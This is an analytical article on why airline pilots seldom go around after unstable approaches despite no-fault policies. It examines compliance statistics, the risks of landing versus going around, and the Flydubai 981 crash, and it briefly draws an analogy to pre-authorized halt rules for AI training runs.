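# Why Pilots Rarely Go Around After Unstable Approaches Despite No-Fault Policies, and What This Implies for Halt Rules at AI Developers

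## What are an unstable approach and a no-fault go-around policy?

An approach is an aircraft's final descent towards a runway. It ends in a landing or a go-around, in which the crew adds power, climbs away and usually tries again. An approach is unstable if, at or below a certain height, the aircraft is outside the airline's limits for flight path, speed, descent rate, thrust or configuration (the setting of flaps and landing gear). Airlines instruct their pilots to go around from an unstable approach. Many also promise in writing not to punish pilots for doing so, which the industry calls a no-fault go-around policy. Yet only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation.

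### From 1,500 feet to the runway

For example, suppose a twin-engine jet is 1,500 feet above the airport, lined up with the runway and descending on the usual three-degree path. Its reference landing speed (VREF), the speed it should have as it crosses the start of the runway, is 135 knots. The crew calculated this from the aircraft's weight and flap setting. At 140 knots over the ground, the jet descends about 740 feet a minute, so touchdown is two minutes and a little under five nautical miles away.

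One pilot, the pilot flying, handles the aircraft, while the other, the pilot monitoring (the "pilot not flying" in older manuals), watches the instruments and makes the standard calls. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so the pilot monitoring may be senior or junior to the pilot flying.

*Stabilized Approach* (2000), a briefing note from the Flight Safety Foundation's task force on approach and landing accidents, set two minimum heights by which an aircraft must be stable: 1,000 feet above the airport in instrument conditions (cloud or poor visibility) and 500 feet in visual conditions. Pilots call these heights gates. To pass a gate, an aircraft must meet all of the task force's criteria at once.

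| Element | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flight path | The aircraft is on the correct path |
| Corrections | Small changes of heading and pitch are enough to stay on it |
| Speed | Not below VREF and not above VREF + 20 knots |
| Configuration | Flaps and gear are in the landing setting |
| Sink rate | At most 1,000 feet per minute; a steeper approach needs a special briefing |
| Power | Appropriate to the configuration, and not below the minimum for approach in the aircraft's manual |
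| Preparation | All briefings and checklists are complete |
| Type of approach | On an instrument landing system, within one dot of the glideslope and localizer (the vertical and lateral radio guidance); in the low-visibility Categories II and III, within the expanded localizer band; on a circling approach, wings level on final at 300 feet |
| Unusual procedures or abnormal conditions | Any departure from the limits above needs a special briefing |

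For the example jet, the speed limits are 135 to 155 knots. The power limit matters because idling engines need several seconds to deliver full power. A jet cannot lose height quickly and slow down at the same time, so if a controller has kept it high and fast, the crew may descend with the engines near idle. A crew that holds normal approach thrust is better able to climb away.

Suppose this has happened, and the jet passes 1,000 feet at 170 knots with the last stage of flap not yet set. The crew must go around if they are in cloud, but in clear air they have another 500 feet, roughly 40 seconds, to lose at least 15 knots, set the flaps and finish the checklist.

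From the gate downwards, the monitoring pilot calls out any value beyond its limit, as Airbus' *Flying Stabilized Approaches* (2022) also instructs. *Unstable Approaches* (2017), from the airlines' trade association IATA, further suggests that one pilot check the aircraft at the gate and call "stable" or "not stable", and that the other answer "continue" or "go-around". It advises repeating a deviation call until the pilot flying has corrected the fault, partly because hearing is among the first senses to suffer under a heavy workload. After a "not stable" call, the other pilot must take corrective action "such as" a go-around, so the guidance does not strictly require one. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice issued on 4 August, told operators to define the expected response along with the call, so that both pilots know what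 to do next.

The limits differ from airline to airline. IATA expects each operator to write its own criteria and suggests, for example, a speed tolerance of plus 5 and minus 0 knots, far tighter than the Foundation's 20. Many airlines have dropped the weather distinction and use a single gate, such as 1,000 feet for every instrument approach, which makes compliance easier to check from recorded flight data. The Civil Aviation Authority also questions the lower gate in good weather, because cloud has no direct effect on how much energy an aircraft carries and a later check may lead to a more rushed approach. Blajev and Curtis, by contrast, proposed in 2017 to put the final decision at 300 feet. The same descent can therefore be unstable at one airline and acceptable at another, which affects any comparison of their statistics.

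The limits still apply after the jet passes the gate. If it drifts outside one at 300 feet for more than a moment, the Foundation's note calls for an immediate go-around. The operator decides how long that moment can last, and the Civil Aviation Authority wants manuals to state this explicitly.

According to IATA, a crew may go around even after the wheels have touched the runway, if the pilot judges it safe, but not once the crew has deployed the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. Blajev and Curtis give the same limit. They also found that most operators specify where on the runway an aircraft should touch down, but very few explain how a crew can tell that the aircraft has floated past that zone. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since asked operators to have procedures for determining the point after landing at which a go-around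 is no longer viable, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Asks Airlines For ‘Committed-To-Stop Point’ For Landings*.

### Trigger, authority and protection

A go-around policy combines a trigger for going around, the authority to act on it, and protection for whoever acts. An airline can have any one of these without the others.

The trigger is the set of limits plus the rule that crews go around if they breach one. The Foundation's note advised crews to prepare for a go-around and land only if the approach is stable, rather than think "we will land unless" something is wrong. In a March 2019 safety alert reported by Flight Safety Foundation, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board wrote, "Never attempt to 'save' an unstabilized approach."

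Authority concerns who may act, and whom they have to ask. Either pilot can call for a go-around, the junior one included, and IATA treats this as essential to the way a crew works together. Nobody on the flight deck needs leave from the company. Nor does the crew ask air traffic control: it informs the controllers, who then arrange the surrounding traffic. (Controllers can also order a go-around themselves.)

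Protection is the no-fault part of the policy. IATA's guidance requires an airline's policy to state that "there will be no punitive response from management to a go-around". This promise applies despite the delay and cost of going around.

Taken literally, that clause protects only the climb away. It does not obviously cover the hurried descent that made the go-around necessary, and a captain who expects questions about the descent may not feel especially protected. The clause also offers nothing to a crew that lands from an unstable approach, and guidance differs on how to treat that crew. IATA's model policy adds that any failure to go around when appropriate "will be followed up", and elsewhere the association asks for "no tolerance" of non-compliance within a just culture, which encourages staff to report incidents but does not excuse wilful or reckless conduct. Blajev and Curtis also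 want airlines to investigate every approach that continues to an unstable landing, but without punishment.

If an airline punishes neither going around nor continuing an unstable approach, its no-fault clause removes a reason to avoid the go-around but gives the crew no disciplinary reason to prefer it. If the airline disciplines crews that continue, they have a disciplinary reason to go around, but they may also have less reason to report what happened.

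### Where the clause came from

The idea took shape in the 1990s. A similar early provision appears in Flight Safety Foundation's *CFIT Checklist* (2022 copy), a form on which operators score their exposure to controlled flight into terrain, the accident in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. A company earns 20 of a possible 130 points for company culture if it "places no negative connotation on a diversion or missed approach" (a missed approach is essentially a go-around from an instrument approach). Flight Safety Foundation's *CFIT-Reduction Products* dates the end of work by the task force behind the checklist to 1995, so the provision existed by then if its wording hasn't changed. It was broader than the later no-fault clause, because a pilot who escapes punishment can still get a reputation for going around too readily.

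The task force on approach and landing accidents followed in 1996. Its operations group began with more than fifty hypotheses drawn from the members' own experience. One was that the lack of no-fault policies made crews reluctant to go around and so led to many landing accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *Killers in Aviation* (1998) reports that the group merged this hypothesis into a wider one, that failure to recognize the need for a go-around, or to fly one, is a major cause of such accidents. The wider hypothesis held up when tested against accident records and observations of normal flights, and the recommendation for no-fault policies was published with it. The specific claim about reluctance was not among the group's eight published conclusions. It entered industry guidance largely through professional judgment, which is credible evidence but not a research finding.

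In the 1998 text, companies were to "declare and support" no-fault policies. The foreword to Flight Safety Foundation's *ALAR Briefing Notes* (2000) replaced "declare" with "implement": "Companies should implement and should support no-fault go-around policies." Training and company management were to reinforce these policies. The briefing notes were part of a tool kit for operators worldwide, so 2000 is a fair date for when the clause became standard advice.

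The promise not to punish pilots for going around became standard advice rather than law. The requirement to go around has stronger backing. IATA's audit standards say an operator "shall" have a policy that requires a go-around from an unstable approach, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, also calls for a published go-around policy. According to CASA's *Issue: go around* (2023), the Australian safety regulator's rules oblige large-aircraft operators to have procedures that cover when a go-around is required. In the United States, FAA's *Verification of Go-Around Callout Written Policy* (2011) was a notice to the inspectors who oversee airlines. These provisions cover the duty to go around and the calls that go with it, while the promise of no punishment appears mostly in guidance, including IATA's. In its 2026 notice, which is also guidance,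 the Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to assure crews that a decision to go around will be "supported and never penalised".

### When the commander may continue

The same notice contains the clearest recent statement of an exception, which is that the aircraft's commander has final authority and may decide that landing is safer. The Civil Aviation Authority left the commander this authority even though it issued the notice after finding, in occurrence reports and operators' data, that pilots were continuing more unstable approaches to a landing.

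To use that authority, the commander should have a "specific, identifiable hazard" that makes the go-around the greater risk on that occasion. The Authority's examples are the condition of an aircraft system, a defined performance limitation, and other aircraft outside their normal flight paths; it also allows for "another clear safety factor". A jet with a failing engine and high ground ahead would presumably qualify. The notice also rules out several reasons:

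- low confidence in flying a go-around, or unease about the manoeuvre
- commercial or schedule pressure
- a feeling that going around is abnormal or undesirable

Busy airspace, which crews often cite, should not normally be enough by itself, because controllers and published procedures already provide for go-arounds.

Under this test, the commander must have a reason to land but can go around without one. Crews give the special briefing in the Foundation's criteria before the approach, when they know that a steep descent or an abnormal condition will take the aircraft outside the ordinary limits. The commander's exception instead applies in the last minute or so of flight, to a hazard that nobody may have planned for, and the person judging the hazard is the one who would otherwise have to go around. How well the exception works depends on what happens afterwards, especially whether anyone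 at the airline asks what the hazard was.

### Pre-authorized halts

The go-around rule is an example of a pre-authorized halt, a stop that named people may or must order once a written condition is met, without asking permission at the time. The two pilots must go around if the approach breaches the limits at or below the gate, unless the commander's exception applies. An AI developer has the same kind of halt if it has put in writing which test result stops a training run and who gives the order.

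When a rule says that someone "may" stop, that person has to decide on the spot whether stopping is worth it, usually under pressure to carry on. When it says they "must" stop under a given condition, whoever wrote the condition has already done most of that weighing, and the person only has to recognize that the condition holds. The definition doesn't include protection from punishment. An organization can authorize a halt and still make life hard for whoever orders it, which the no-fault clause was meant to prevent.

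## How many unstable approaches end in a go-around?

About 3 in 100 unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to the counts behind the usual figure and a later count from the United States. The counts come from different methods and agree fairly well. But they do not quite measure compliance with each airline's own rule, and the share changes a good deal with the definition of an unstable approach.

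### Where the 3 percent comes from

Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5 to 4.0 percent of all approaches are unstable, and that 95 to 97 percent of the crews flying them continue to a landing. They cite a review of the year's accidents that James Burin of Flight Safety Foundation gave at a 2011 air safety seminar, and two works by Robin Pursey, a 2011 talk on pilot training and an undated Airbus study of go-around compliance. They also cite James Klinect, who reported in 2013 on line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew does.

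Curtis's slides from the same project, *Go Around Decision Making*, separate the results by source. They list 4 percent of approaches as unstable and 3 percent compliance for Airbus, against 3.4 percent and 4 percent for the audits. Curtis also gives 3 percent compliance from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme in which US airlines pool flight data with the FAA. He credits Burin only with an estimate of how many accidents a go-around would have prevented, so Burin was probably relaying other people's compliance figures. *The Rare Go-Around* (Donoghue, 2012), an editorial in the Foundation's magazine, also traced the numbers to Airbus and the FAA, but put compliance slightly lower, at 2 to 3 percent. Many documents repeat the 3 percent figure, but it seems to rest on these three sets of data.

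The audits are probably the smallest of these sources. Klinect's title mentions 20,000 observations. If each observation was one flight and 3.4 percent of approaches were unstable, there were about 680 unstable approaches, and a 4 percent go-around rate gives about 27 go-arounds. With so few, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 6 percent. The pilots also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more likely to go around. ASIAS uses flight recordings, with no observer in the cockpit, and its figure is about the same.

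Most of this evidence became public through talks, slides and conference proceedings. Blajev and Curtis concede that the studies in this field are somewhat subjective, and base their case on the studies' agreement with one another. That seems reasonable, since flight recorders and human observers are unlikely to be wrong in the same way and by the same amount.

### In a million approaches

Flight Safety Foundation's announcement of the 2017 report, *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), gave rounded figures: 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and about 3 percent of those end in a go-around. At those rates, an airline with 500 landings a day would have 140 unstable approaches a week. Its crews would go around from about four of them and land from the rest.

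The total number of go-arounds provides a check, because counting them doesn't require a definition of "unstable". Figuet (2023) found between 1.5 and 6 go-arounds per thousand approaches at large European airports, and flight data in the report by Blajev and Curtis showed 2.9 per thousand. These totals include go-arounds made for any reason, such as an aircraft still on the runway. Even if all 2,900 go-arounds per million approaches had followed an unstable approach, only 7 percent of the 40,000 unstable approaches would have ended in a go-around. At Figuet's highest rate, the share would be at most 15 percent.

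Most go-arounds have causes other than an unstable approach. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a joint study by US government and industry, used airline flight data and safety reports from 2015 to 2018. It found that pilots initiated about 70 percent of go-arounds and controllers the rest. Roughly a third of the pilots' go-arounds, or a little under a quarter of the total, were because of an unstable approach. That share of the 2,900 go-arounds is about 680, or 1.7 percent of the 40,000 unstable approaches. This figure is only approximate because it combines data from different fleets and years. But if 30 percent of unstable approaches ended in a go-around, this cause alone would produce 12 go-arounds per thousand approaches, twice the highest total that Figuet found for all causes together.

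The team also measured the rate directly and found that 3 percent of US approaches were unstable. Pilots went around on 3 percent of those, or about 900 of every million approaches overall.

### One exceedance or three

Strictly speaking, the compliance rate is how often pilots go around when their airline's rules require it for an unstable approach. Pooled data can't measure this exactly, because airlines have different rules and an analyst has to apply one definition to all of them. That definition is often much looser than the airlines' own rules. Data4Safety, a European programme coordinated by the EU's aviation safety agency, details one such definition in its *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022). Blajev and Curtis describe the others.

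| Who counts | When an approach is unstable |
|---|---|
| Most airlines' go-around policies | One or more limits exceeded |
| Flight data programmes of organizations that spoke to Blajev and Curtis off the record | More than one limit exceeded |
| ASIAS, as of 2014 | More than two limits exceeded, either between 1,000 and 500 feet or below 500 feet |
| Data4Safety | Three criteria met between 1,000 and 500 feet, or one below 500 feet (more for a few criteria that apply only higher up) |

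A jet that passes 1,000 feet at 170 knots, 15 knots too fast, with the last stage of flap not yet set, must go around if its airline has a single gate at 1,000 feet. If the engines are still near idle, the jet is outside three limits, and ASIAS would also count the approach as unstable. If the crew has already brought the power up, only speed and flaps are outside the limits. A crew that then slows down, sets the flaps by 500 feet and lands has broken the airline's rule, but ASIAS would not count the approach as unstable.

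The share of approaches counted as unstable depends partly on where analysts set the thresholds, as well as on how many they use. Data4Safety tested its method on about 1.4 million flights and found that a sink-rate limit of 1,000 feet per minute, the same as the Foundation's, falsely flagged many approaches when an aircraft had to exceed it for only three seconds. It settled on 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds. It also stopped checking the glideslope and localizer below 500 feet, because deviations grow quickly near the ground even on a good approach, and on runways without an instrument landing system the recorded values can be random. It defines low thrust as the lowest 1 percent of values recorded for each combination of aircraft and engine, rather than by a fixed limit.

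A narrower definition of "unstable" gives a higher compliance rate, because crews go around more often from bad approaches than from mild ones. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that 16 percent of what it called "egregious" unstable approaches ended in a go-around, compared with 3 percent of all unstable approaches. The 2014 ASIAS definition leaves out approaches with one or two exceedances, although most airline rules require a go-around from these too. Suppose that including them tripled the number of unstable approaches from 30,000 to 90,000 per million, and that crews went around from 1 percent of the additional 60,000. Crews would then go around from 1,500 of the 90,000 unstable approaches, a compliance rate of 1.7 percent. The figures for the additional approaches are invented, but including mild cases will lower the rate as long as crews go around from them less often.

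Other errors make compliance look lower than it is. A pooled count can include approaches from which the rules did not require a go-around. The crew may have been in clear air and had until 500 feet to become stable, or may have specially briefed a steep approach. The commander may have had a good reason to land, or the data may have wrongly flagged the approach as unstable. The count also leaves out crews who see the problem at 1,500 feet and go around there, because they never reach the gate. These cases would have to be very common to raise compliance much. If half of the unstable approaches in the count did not require a go-around, and every go-around came from the other half, compliance would rise from 3 to 6 percent.

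### Why 17 percent is a different quantity

The Foundation's task force on approach and landing accidents examined 76 accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. Blajev and Curtis report that crews initiated a go-around in 17 percent of them, or about 13 events, which was fewer than the analysts had expected. The 17 percent figure is still cited, but because it covers only accidents and serious incidents, comparing it with the 3 percent doesn't show that crews used to go around far more often.

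The 3 percent is a share of all unstable approaches, nearly all of which end without damage. The 17 percent is a share of flights that had already gone badly wrong, whether or not the approach was unstable. It therefore excludes every smooth go-around and every unstable approach that ended in an ordinary landing. A go-around in which the crew lost control while climbing away would count towards the 17 percent, even though it would not be a success for the policy.

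The task force's figure therefore shows that in most of these 76 events the crew did not try to go around. It can't show how often crews in general complied, and the drop from 17 to 3 percent is not evidence that compliance declined. The 17 percent is close to the 16 percent for egregious approaches only by coincidence.

### Differences between airlines

In its study of go-around compliance, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team singled out the variation between carriers as the most significant. The 3 percent average could therefore combine many airlines near zero with a few that do much better, but the team did not publish the carriers' rates. It called for more research into whether training, culture or something else explains the gap.

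The team could compare carriers within one pool of data, so differences in how airlines count unstable approaches should matter less, but differences in their rules may still affect the comparison. An airline that lets crews continue an unstable approach to 500 feet in good weather will show fewer go-arounds between 1,000 and 500 feet than one that requires approaches to be stable by 1,000 feet in all weather, even if pilots at both airlines follow the rules equally often.

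Blajev and Curtis have some off-the-record evidence from individual organizations. Most of those that tracked compliance had rates of 3 to 5 percent and had stayed at that level for a long time, although a couple of airlines indicated that theirs approached 100 percent. These figures are probably not typical, since an airline that measures compliance is likely to take it more seriously than one that doesn't.

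The US average also limits how many such exceptions there can be. If 3 percent of all unstable approaches in the pool end in a go-around, airlines with near-perfect compliance can account for at most about 3 percent of those approaches. These airlines may be small, have very few unstable approaches, operate outside the United States, or use their own definition.

### Is compliance changing?

The go-around rate in the United States may have risen slightly. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's 2022 report mentions a marginal recent increase in go-arounds from unstable approaches. Its companion document, *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), puts the rate at under 5 percent for unstable approaches and at 18 percent for egregious ones, the latter after an upward trend. The document's revision log records only changes to deadlines since December 2022, so these figures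 are as old as the 2022 report. They come from the team's regular metrics and may cover more recent flights than the 2015 to 2018 data. A rise from 3 percent to just under 5 would be large in relative terms, but more than 95 percent of unstable approaches would still end in a landing.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, has better data on how the rate of unstable approaches changes over time. FlightGlobal reported monthly figures from IATA's flight data exchange, which collects recordings from many airlines. There were around 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 operations throughout 2018 and 2019 and in early 2020, then about 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Low thrust and high airspeed contributed most. IATA warned airlines in a notice, *Unstable Approaches During Reduced Operations*, and urged crews to keep to the criteria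 and review go-around actions. According to IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), the rate later fell back to acceptable levels, then began to rise again in November and December 2020.

The normal rate of unstable approaches in this exchange is 1 to 1.5 percent, less than half of what Airbus and the audits found. Even the May 2020 peak of 3.7 percent was no higher than the Foundation's figure for ordinary times. This is probably because the exchange uses stricter criteria or its members are more careful than the average airline. Comparing its rate with those from other sources is therefore risky. Comparing its own months with each other is much safer, though less so in 2020, because the flights that continued through the pandemic were hardly a normal sample of routes, airports and crews. The exchange's published figures also cover only unstable approaches, not what the crews did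 next.

In the most recent report of a change, the UK Civil Aviation Authority found in August 2026 that crews were continuing more unstable approaches to a landing. It did not publish the size of the increase or the number of approaches it covered. The increase could come from more traffic, more unstable approaches per flight, fuller reporting, or crews going around less often when they should.

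Of these, falling compliance is the least likely to explain a large increase. If 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, 97 in every 100 already end in a landing. If UK crews stopped going around from unstable approaches altogether, landings would rise from 97 to 100, or about 3 percent. Doubling compliance to 6 percent would likewise cut landings by only about 3 percent, which an ordinary change in traffic could easily hide. So if UK airlines started near the usual rate, a marked rise in landings from unstable approaches means that there were more unstable approaches or that the regulator learned of more of them. Worse compliance could account for much of the rise only at airlines where a large share of crews had been going around.

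## Is it more dangerous to land or to go around?

Landing from an unstable approach is much more likely to end in a mishap than landing from a stable one, but most of these mishaps damage the aircraft rather than kill anyone. Go-arounds seldom end in an accident, though some of those accidents kill everyone on board. The main studies each look at only one of the two choices, and none compares crews that landed from unstable approaches with crews that went around from similar ones. Any verdict therefore depends on combining separate and rather uneven evidence.

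### Landing from an unstable approach

The most recent figure comes from the Civil Aviation Authority's 2026 notice. In UK data from 2024 and 2025, unstable approaches that crews continued were 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event. Most of these events were hard landings, deep landings (touching down too far along the runway) and tail strikes, in which the rear of the fuselage hits the ground. Runway excursions, in which the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, were less common.

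The Authority gave the ratio without the number of events or the rate for stable approaches, so a continued unstable approach might end badly one time in twenty or one time in a thousand. Part of the ratio also reflects a single error counted at two points, because an aircraft that is high and fast at 500 feet tends to float along the runway and land deep a few seconds later. If the example jet crosses the start of the runway at 155 knots instead of its reference speed of 135, it has about 32 percent more kinetic energy to lose before the runway ends. Gusty wind can cause both an unstable approach and a hard landing, and a crew that goes around will often come back to the same wind, so going around would probably not remove all of the extra risk.

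For runway excursions there are older and more detailed data. Blajev and Curtis cite a Flight Safety Foundation study of 16 years of excursions, in which 48 percent of those on landing followed an unstable approach. The other 52 percent followed a stable approach that went wrong during the landing itself. Slides by Curtis give the numbers: 243 overruns, of which 63 percent followed an unstable approach, and 277 veer-offs to the side. (The slides' percentages for veer-offs add up to 110, but the overall 48 percent works only if about a third of veer-offs followed an unstable approach.)

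About 4 percent of approaches are unstable. If they produce 48 percent of the excursions, and the other 96 percent of approaches produce the rest, an excursion is about 22 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. That is well below the UK ratio, perhaps because more has to go wrong for a plane to run off a runway than to land hard or deep.

A Boeing analysis of overruns from 2003 to 2010, which Blajev and Curtis also cite, found that 68 percent followed stable approaches, compared with 37 percent in the Foundation's study. By the same arithmetic, an unstable approach makes an overrun about 11 times as likely on Boeing's figures and about 41 times as likely on the Foundation's. The two studies may have defined "unstable" differently. The extra risk is large in both, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

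### Could go-arounds prevent 54 percent of accidents?

Flight Safety Foundation has made a much bolder claim, that deciding to go around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. Rodolfo Quevedo, then the Foundation's director of global programs, explained the figure to an aviation news outlet (Trautvetter, *Study*, 2013). In 2011, 65 percent of accidents happened during approach and landing, and the Foundation judged that a go-around could prevent 83 percent of such accidents. Multiplying the two gives 54 percent. Curtis called this "very simple analysis and math" at a 2014 safety summit, according to the Foundation's account of the event.

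The multiplication is correct, but the 83 percent means different things in the Foundation's own documents. Quevedo and Curtis applied it to all approach and landing accidents, and Curtis's slides credit it to James Burin's 2011 talk. The summary of the 2017 report by Blajev and Curtis takes it from the study of runway excursions, but still multiplies it by the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing. This is valid only if a go-around would prevent hard landings, collisions with terrain and other approach and landing accidents as reliably as it prevents excursions, and the report gives no evidence for that. Its background chapter instead cites Burin for "more than 80 percent" of approach and landing accidents.

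If the 83 percent figure applies to excursions, the result is much smaller. Excursions made up 33 percent of accidents from 1994 to 2010 and, according to IATA's 2025 safety report, 20 percent from 2016 to 2025.

| What a go-around is assumed to prevent | Calculation | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 83% of approach and landing accidents | 65% × 83% | 54% |
| 83% of excursions, at their 1994–2010 share | 33% × 83% | 27% |
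| 83% of excursions, at their 2016–2025 share | 20% × 83% | 17% |
| Every excursion after an unstable approach, at the 2016–2025 share | 20% × 48% | 10% |

The lower three figures are rough because they include take-off excursions, which no go-around can prevent, and leave out landing accidents other than excursions. Still, Flight Safety Foundation's *Failure to Mitigate* calculated a reduction in the same range. It found that go-around policies that worked half the time would cut the accident rate by 10 to 18 percent, which implies 20 to 36 percent if they always worked.

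Of the 51 accidents IATA counted in 2025, 24 (47 percent) were of types that a go-around could most plausibly have prevented: nine tail strikes, seven runway excursions, four hard landings, three touchdowns wholly or partly off the runway and one controlled flight into terrain. This is a generous upper estimate, because IATA's tail strikes include those on take-off.

The 10 percent row is the most relevant to the go-around rule at the gates. A check at 1,000 or 500 feet can't catch a stable approach that goes wrong just above the runway. To prevent that excursion, the crew would have to go around in the last seconds before touchdown or just after it, when both the decision and the manoeuvre are harder. The 54 percent figure is based on the assumption that they would. It also doesn't subtract the accidents that the extra go-arounds would cause. A figure between 10 and 35 percent is easier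 to defend.

### What goes wrong in a go-around

In a go-around, the crew applies high thrust to an aircraft that is slow, close to the ground and trimmed for descent. On a jet with engines under the wings, the added thrust pushes the nose up. The pilots must hold the right climb angle, retract the flaps in stages, raise the landing gear, follow a new route and talk to the controller, all within about a minute. Most pilots rarely do this outside a simulator. Blajev and Curtis report that a short-haul pilot averages one or two go-arounds a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two to three years.

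Their project included a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports published between 2000 and 2012. The reviewers judged 18 high risk, 25 moderate risk and 21 free of risk from the go-around itself. In 34 of the 43 risky cases, the danger came from how the pilots flew or managed the manoeuvre. Failing to start the climb properly was twice as common as losing control of the flight path later. Air traffic control was the source of the danger in eight cases. In five of these, controllers misjudged the spacing between the aircraft going around and another taking off.

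Because the reviewers chose from events that someone had already investigated, these numbers can't show how often go-arounds go wrong. They are more useful for comparing bad go-arounds with less bad ones:

| Circumstance | High-risk go-arounds | Moderate-risk go-arounds |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach of procedures beforehand | 72% | 28% |
| Delay in deciding to go around | 39% | 8% |
| Complex situation at the time of the decision | 50% | 8% |

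High-risk go-arounds were also more likely to begin below the minimum height for deciding to land, and to surprise the crew. They were less likely to follow an unstable approach. So a prompt go-around at the gate, which the rule requires, is probably one of the safer kinds.

The project also found that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running short of fuel. The share among all go-arounds is probably lower, because crews have more reason to report a go-around that went badly than one that went well. The summary of the 2017 document obscures this difference by referring to one in ten go-arounds "as reported by flight crews".

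Flight recordings don't have this bias. The project examined more than 1,500 go-arounds from almost 500,000 flights. Crews exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4 percent of go-arounds by single-aisle jets and 3.4 percent by twin-aisle jets. This is only one type of error, and usually a minor one, but it was more common when the go-around followed an unstable approach, which makes sense if the aircraft was already too fast.

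The severity of accidents is an argument against going around. Of the 98 runway excursions that IATA counted from 2016 to 2025, eight were fatal, killing 82 people. Loss of control in flight accounted for more than 37 percent of fatal accidents over the past decade. It can happen in any phase of flight, but Blajev and Curtis note that the risk is higher in go-arounds than in other phases, relative to the time crews spend in them.

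### Flydubai 981

On the night of 19 March 2016, a Flydubai Boeing 737-800 was making its second approach to Rostov-on-Don in Russia. The crew had abandoned the first because of a warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), then circled for about an hour and three quarters. According to SKYbrary's *B738, Rostov-on-Don Russia, 2016*, a summary of the official investigation, the airspeed jumped by 15 knots in one second at about 1,000 feet. The captain called for a go-around and set full thrust.

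The captain probably had in mind the escape manoeuvre for wind shear, in which the crew uses maximum thrust and leaves the flaps and gear alone. The first officer suggested the flap setting for an ordinary go-around, and the captain accepted it. Full thrust on a fairly light aircraft, with the flaps and gear coming up, raised the nose strongly. The captain pushed the control column forward for more than 40 seconds, then held the nose-down trim for 12 seconds, apparently to relieve the force on his arms. The aircraft dived from about 3,350 feet and hit the ground a minute after the go-around had begun. All 62 people on board died. The first officer had recognized the danger, but he coached the captain and tried to take over only when it was too late.

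The decision to go around was correct. According to the investigators, one contributory factor was that the captain was not mentally ready for a second go-around, because he was set on landing. A pilot who expected to go around, and had done so often, might have flown it better, so go-arounds may be dangerous partly because pilots rarely fly them.

### If every crew complied

Full compliance would make them far less rare. As an example, assume the following:

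- Crews now go around 2,900 times per million approaches, for all reasons.
- 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and 3 percent of those already end in a go-around.
- Approaches become unstable as often as before.

Of every million approaches, 40,000 are unstable, and crews now go around from 1,200 of these and land from the other 38,800. If they went around from all 40,000, total go-arounds, including those from stable approaches, would rise about fourteenfold to 41,700, or from one approach in 340 to one in 24. A short-haul pilot would go around 14 to 29 times a year. An airport with 40 landings an hour would have a go-around every 36 minutes instead of every eight or nine hours, and controllers would have to make space for each one among the departing aircraft. The rise would be smaller if crews slowed down earlier to avoid going around, or if airlines stopped requiring go-arounds from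 the mildest cases, as some in the industry propose.

It is not clear that full compliance would save lives. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA, so full compliance would add about 1.5 million go-arounds a year. Of the eight fatal accidents that year, only two, a runway excursion and a controlled flight into terrain, were clearly of a type that a go-around might prevent. IATA put four others in a category mostly for accidents with too little information to classify. If the extra go-arounds prevented two fatal accidents a year, they would have to cause fewer than one per 750,000 go-arounds to reduce the total.

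There is little evidence on how often go-arounds end in fatal accidents. The 64 reviewed events included nine fatal accidents during go-arounds. If airlines made 30 million flights a year from 2000 to 2012 and went around as often as they do now, there was one such accident per 125,000 go-arounds. The accident rate for all flights fell by almost two thirds between 2005 and 2025. If go-arounds have become safer to the same degree, the rate would now be about one in 350,000, and the extra 1.5 million go-arounds would cause about four fatal accidents a year.

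This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The review left out some accidents, which lowers the estimate. But descending below the landing minimums was a notable precursor of the nine fatal accidents, so some of those aircraft might have crashed even without a go-around. Pilots would also be better at going around if they did it every few weeks. In 2025, crews must have flown roughly 112,000 go-arounds, and IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents, though it had yet to classify some of that year's crashes.

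There is good evidence that landing from an unstable approach leads to more hard landings, tail strikes and runway excursions, but not that going around from every approach that is unstable under today's criteria would mean fewer deaths. The case for a go-around is presumably strongest when the aircraft is far outside the limits and when the crew decides early.

### Why most pilots never see the harm

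The same traffic figures show how little a pilot can learn about this risk from experience. If each of the 38.7 million flights in 2025 made one approach, 4 percent of approaches were unstable, and crews continued 97 percent of those to a landing, there were about 1.5 million continued unstable approaches. Even if all 51 of the year's accidents had followed one of them, which the evidence contradicts, the risk would be only about 1 in 29,000 per continued approach.

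This deliberately overestimates the risk, because the 51 accidents include events such as six cases of ground damage and two mid-air collisions. If we count only the seven runway excursions and assume that 48 percent of them followed an unstable approach, the risk is about 1 in 450,000.

At the usual rates, a pilot who flies 500 approaches a year for 35 years will have about 700 unstable ones, and the crew will land from about 680 of them. Even if 1 in 29,000 such landings ends in an accident, about 98 in 100 of these pilots would retire without one. After hundreds of uneventful landings, crews may come to think the limits are too cautious.

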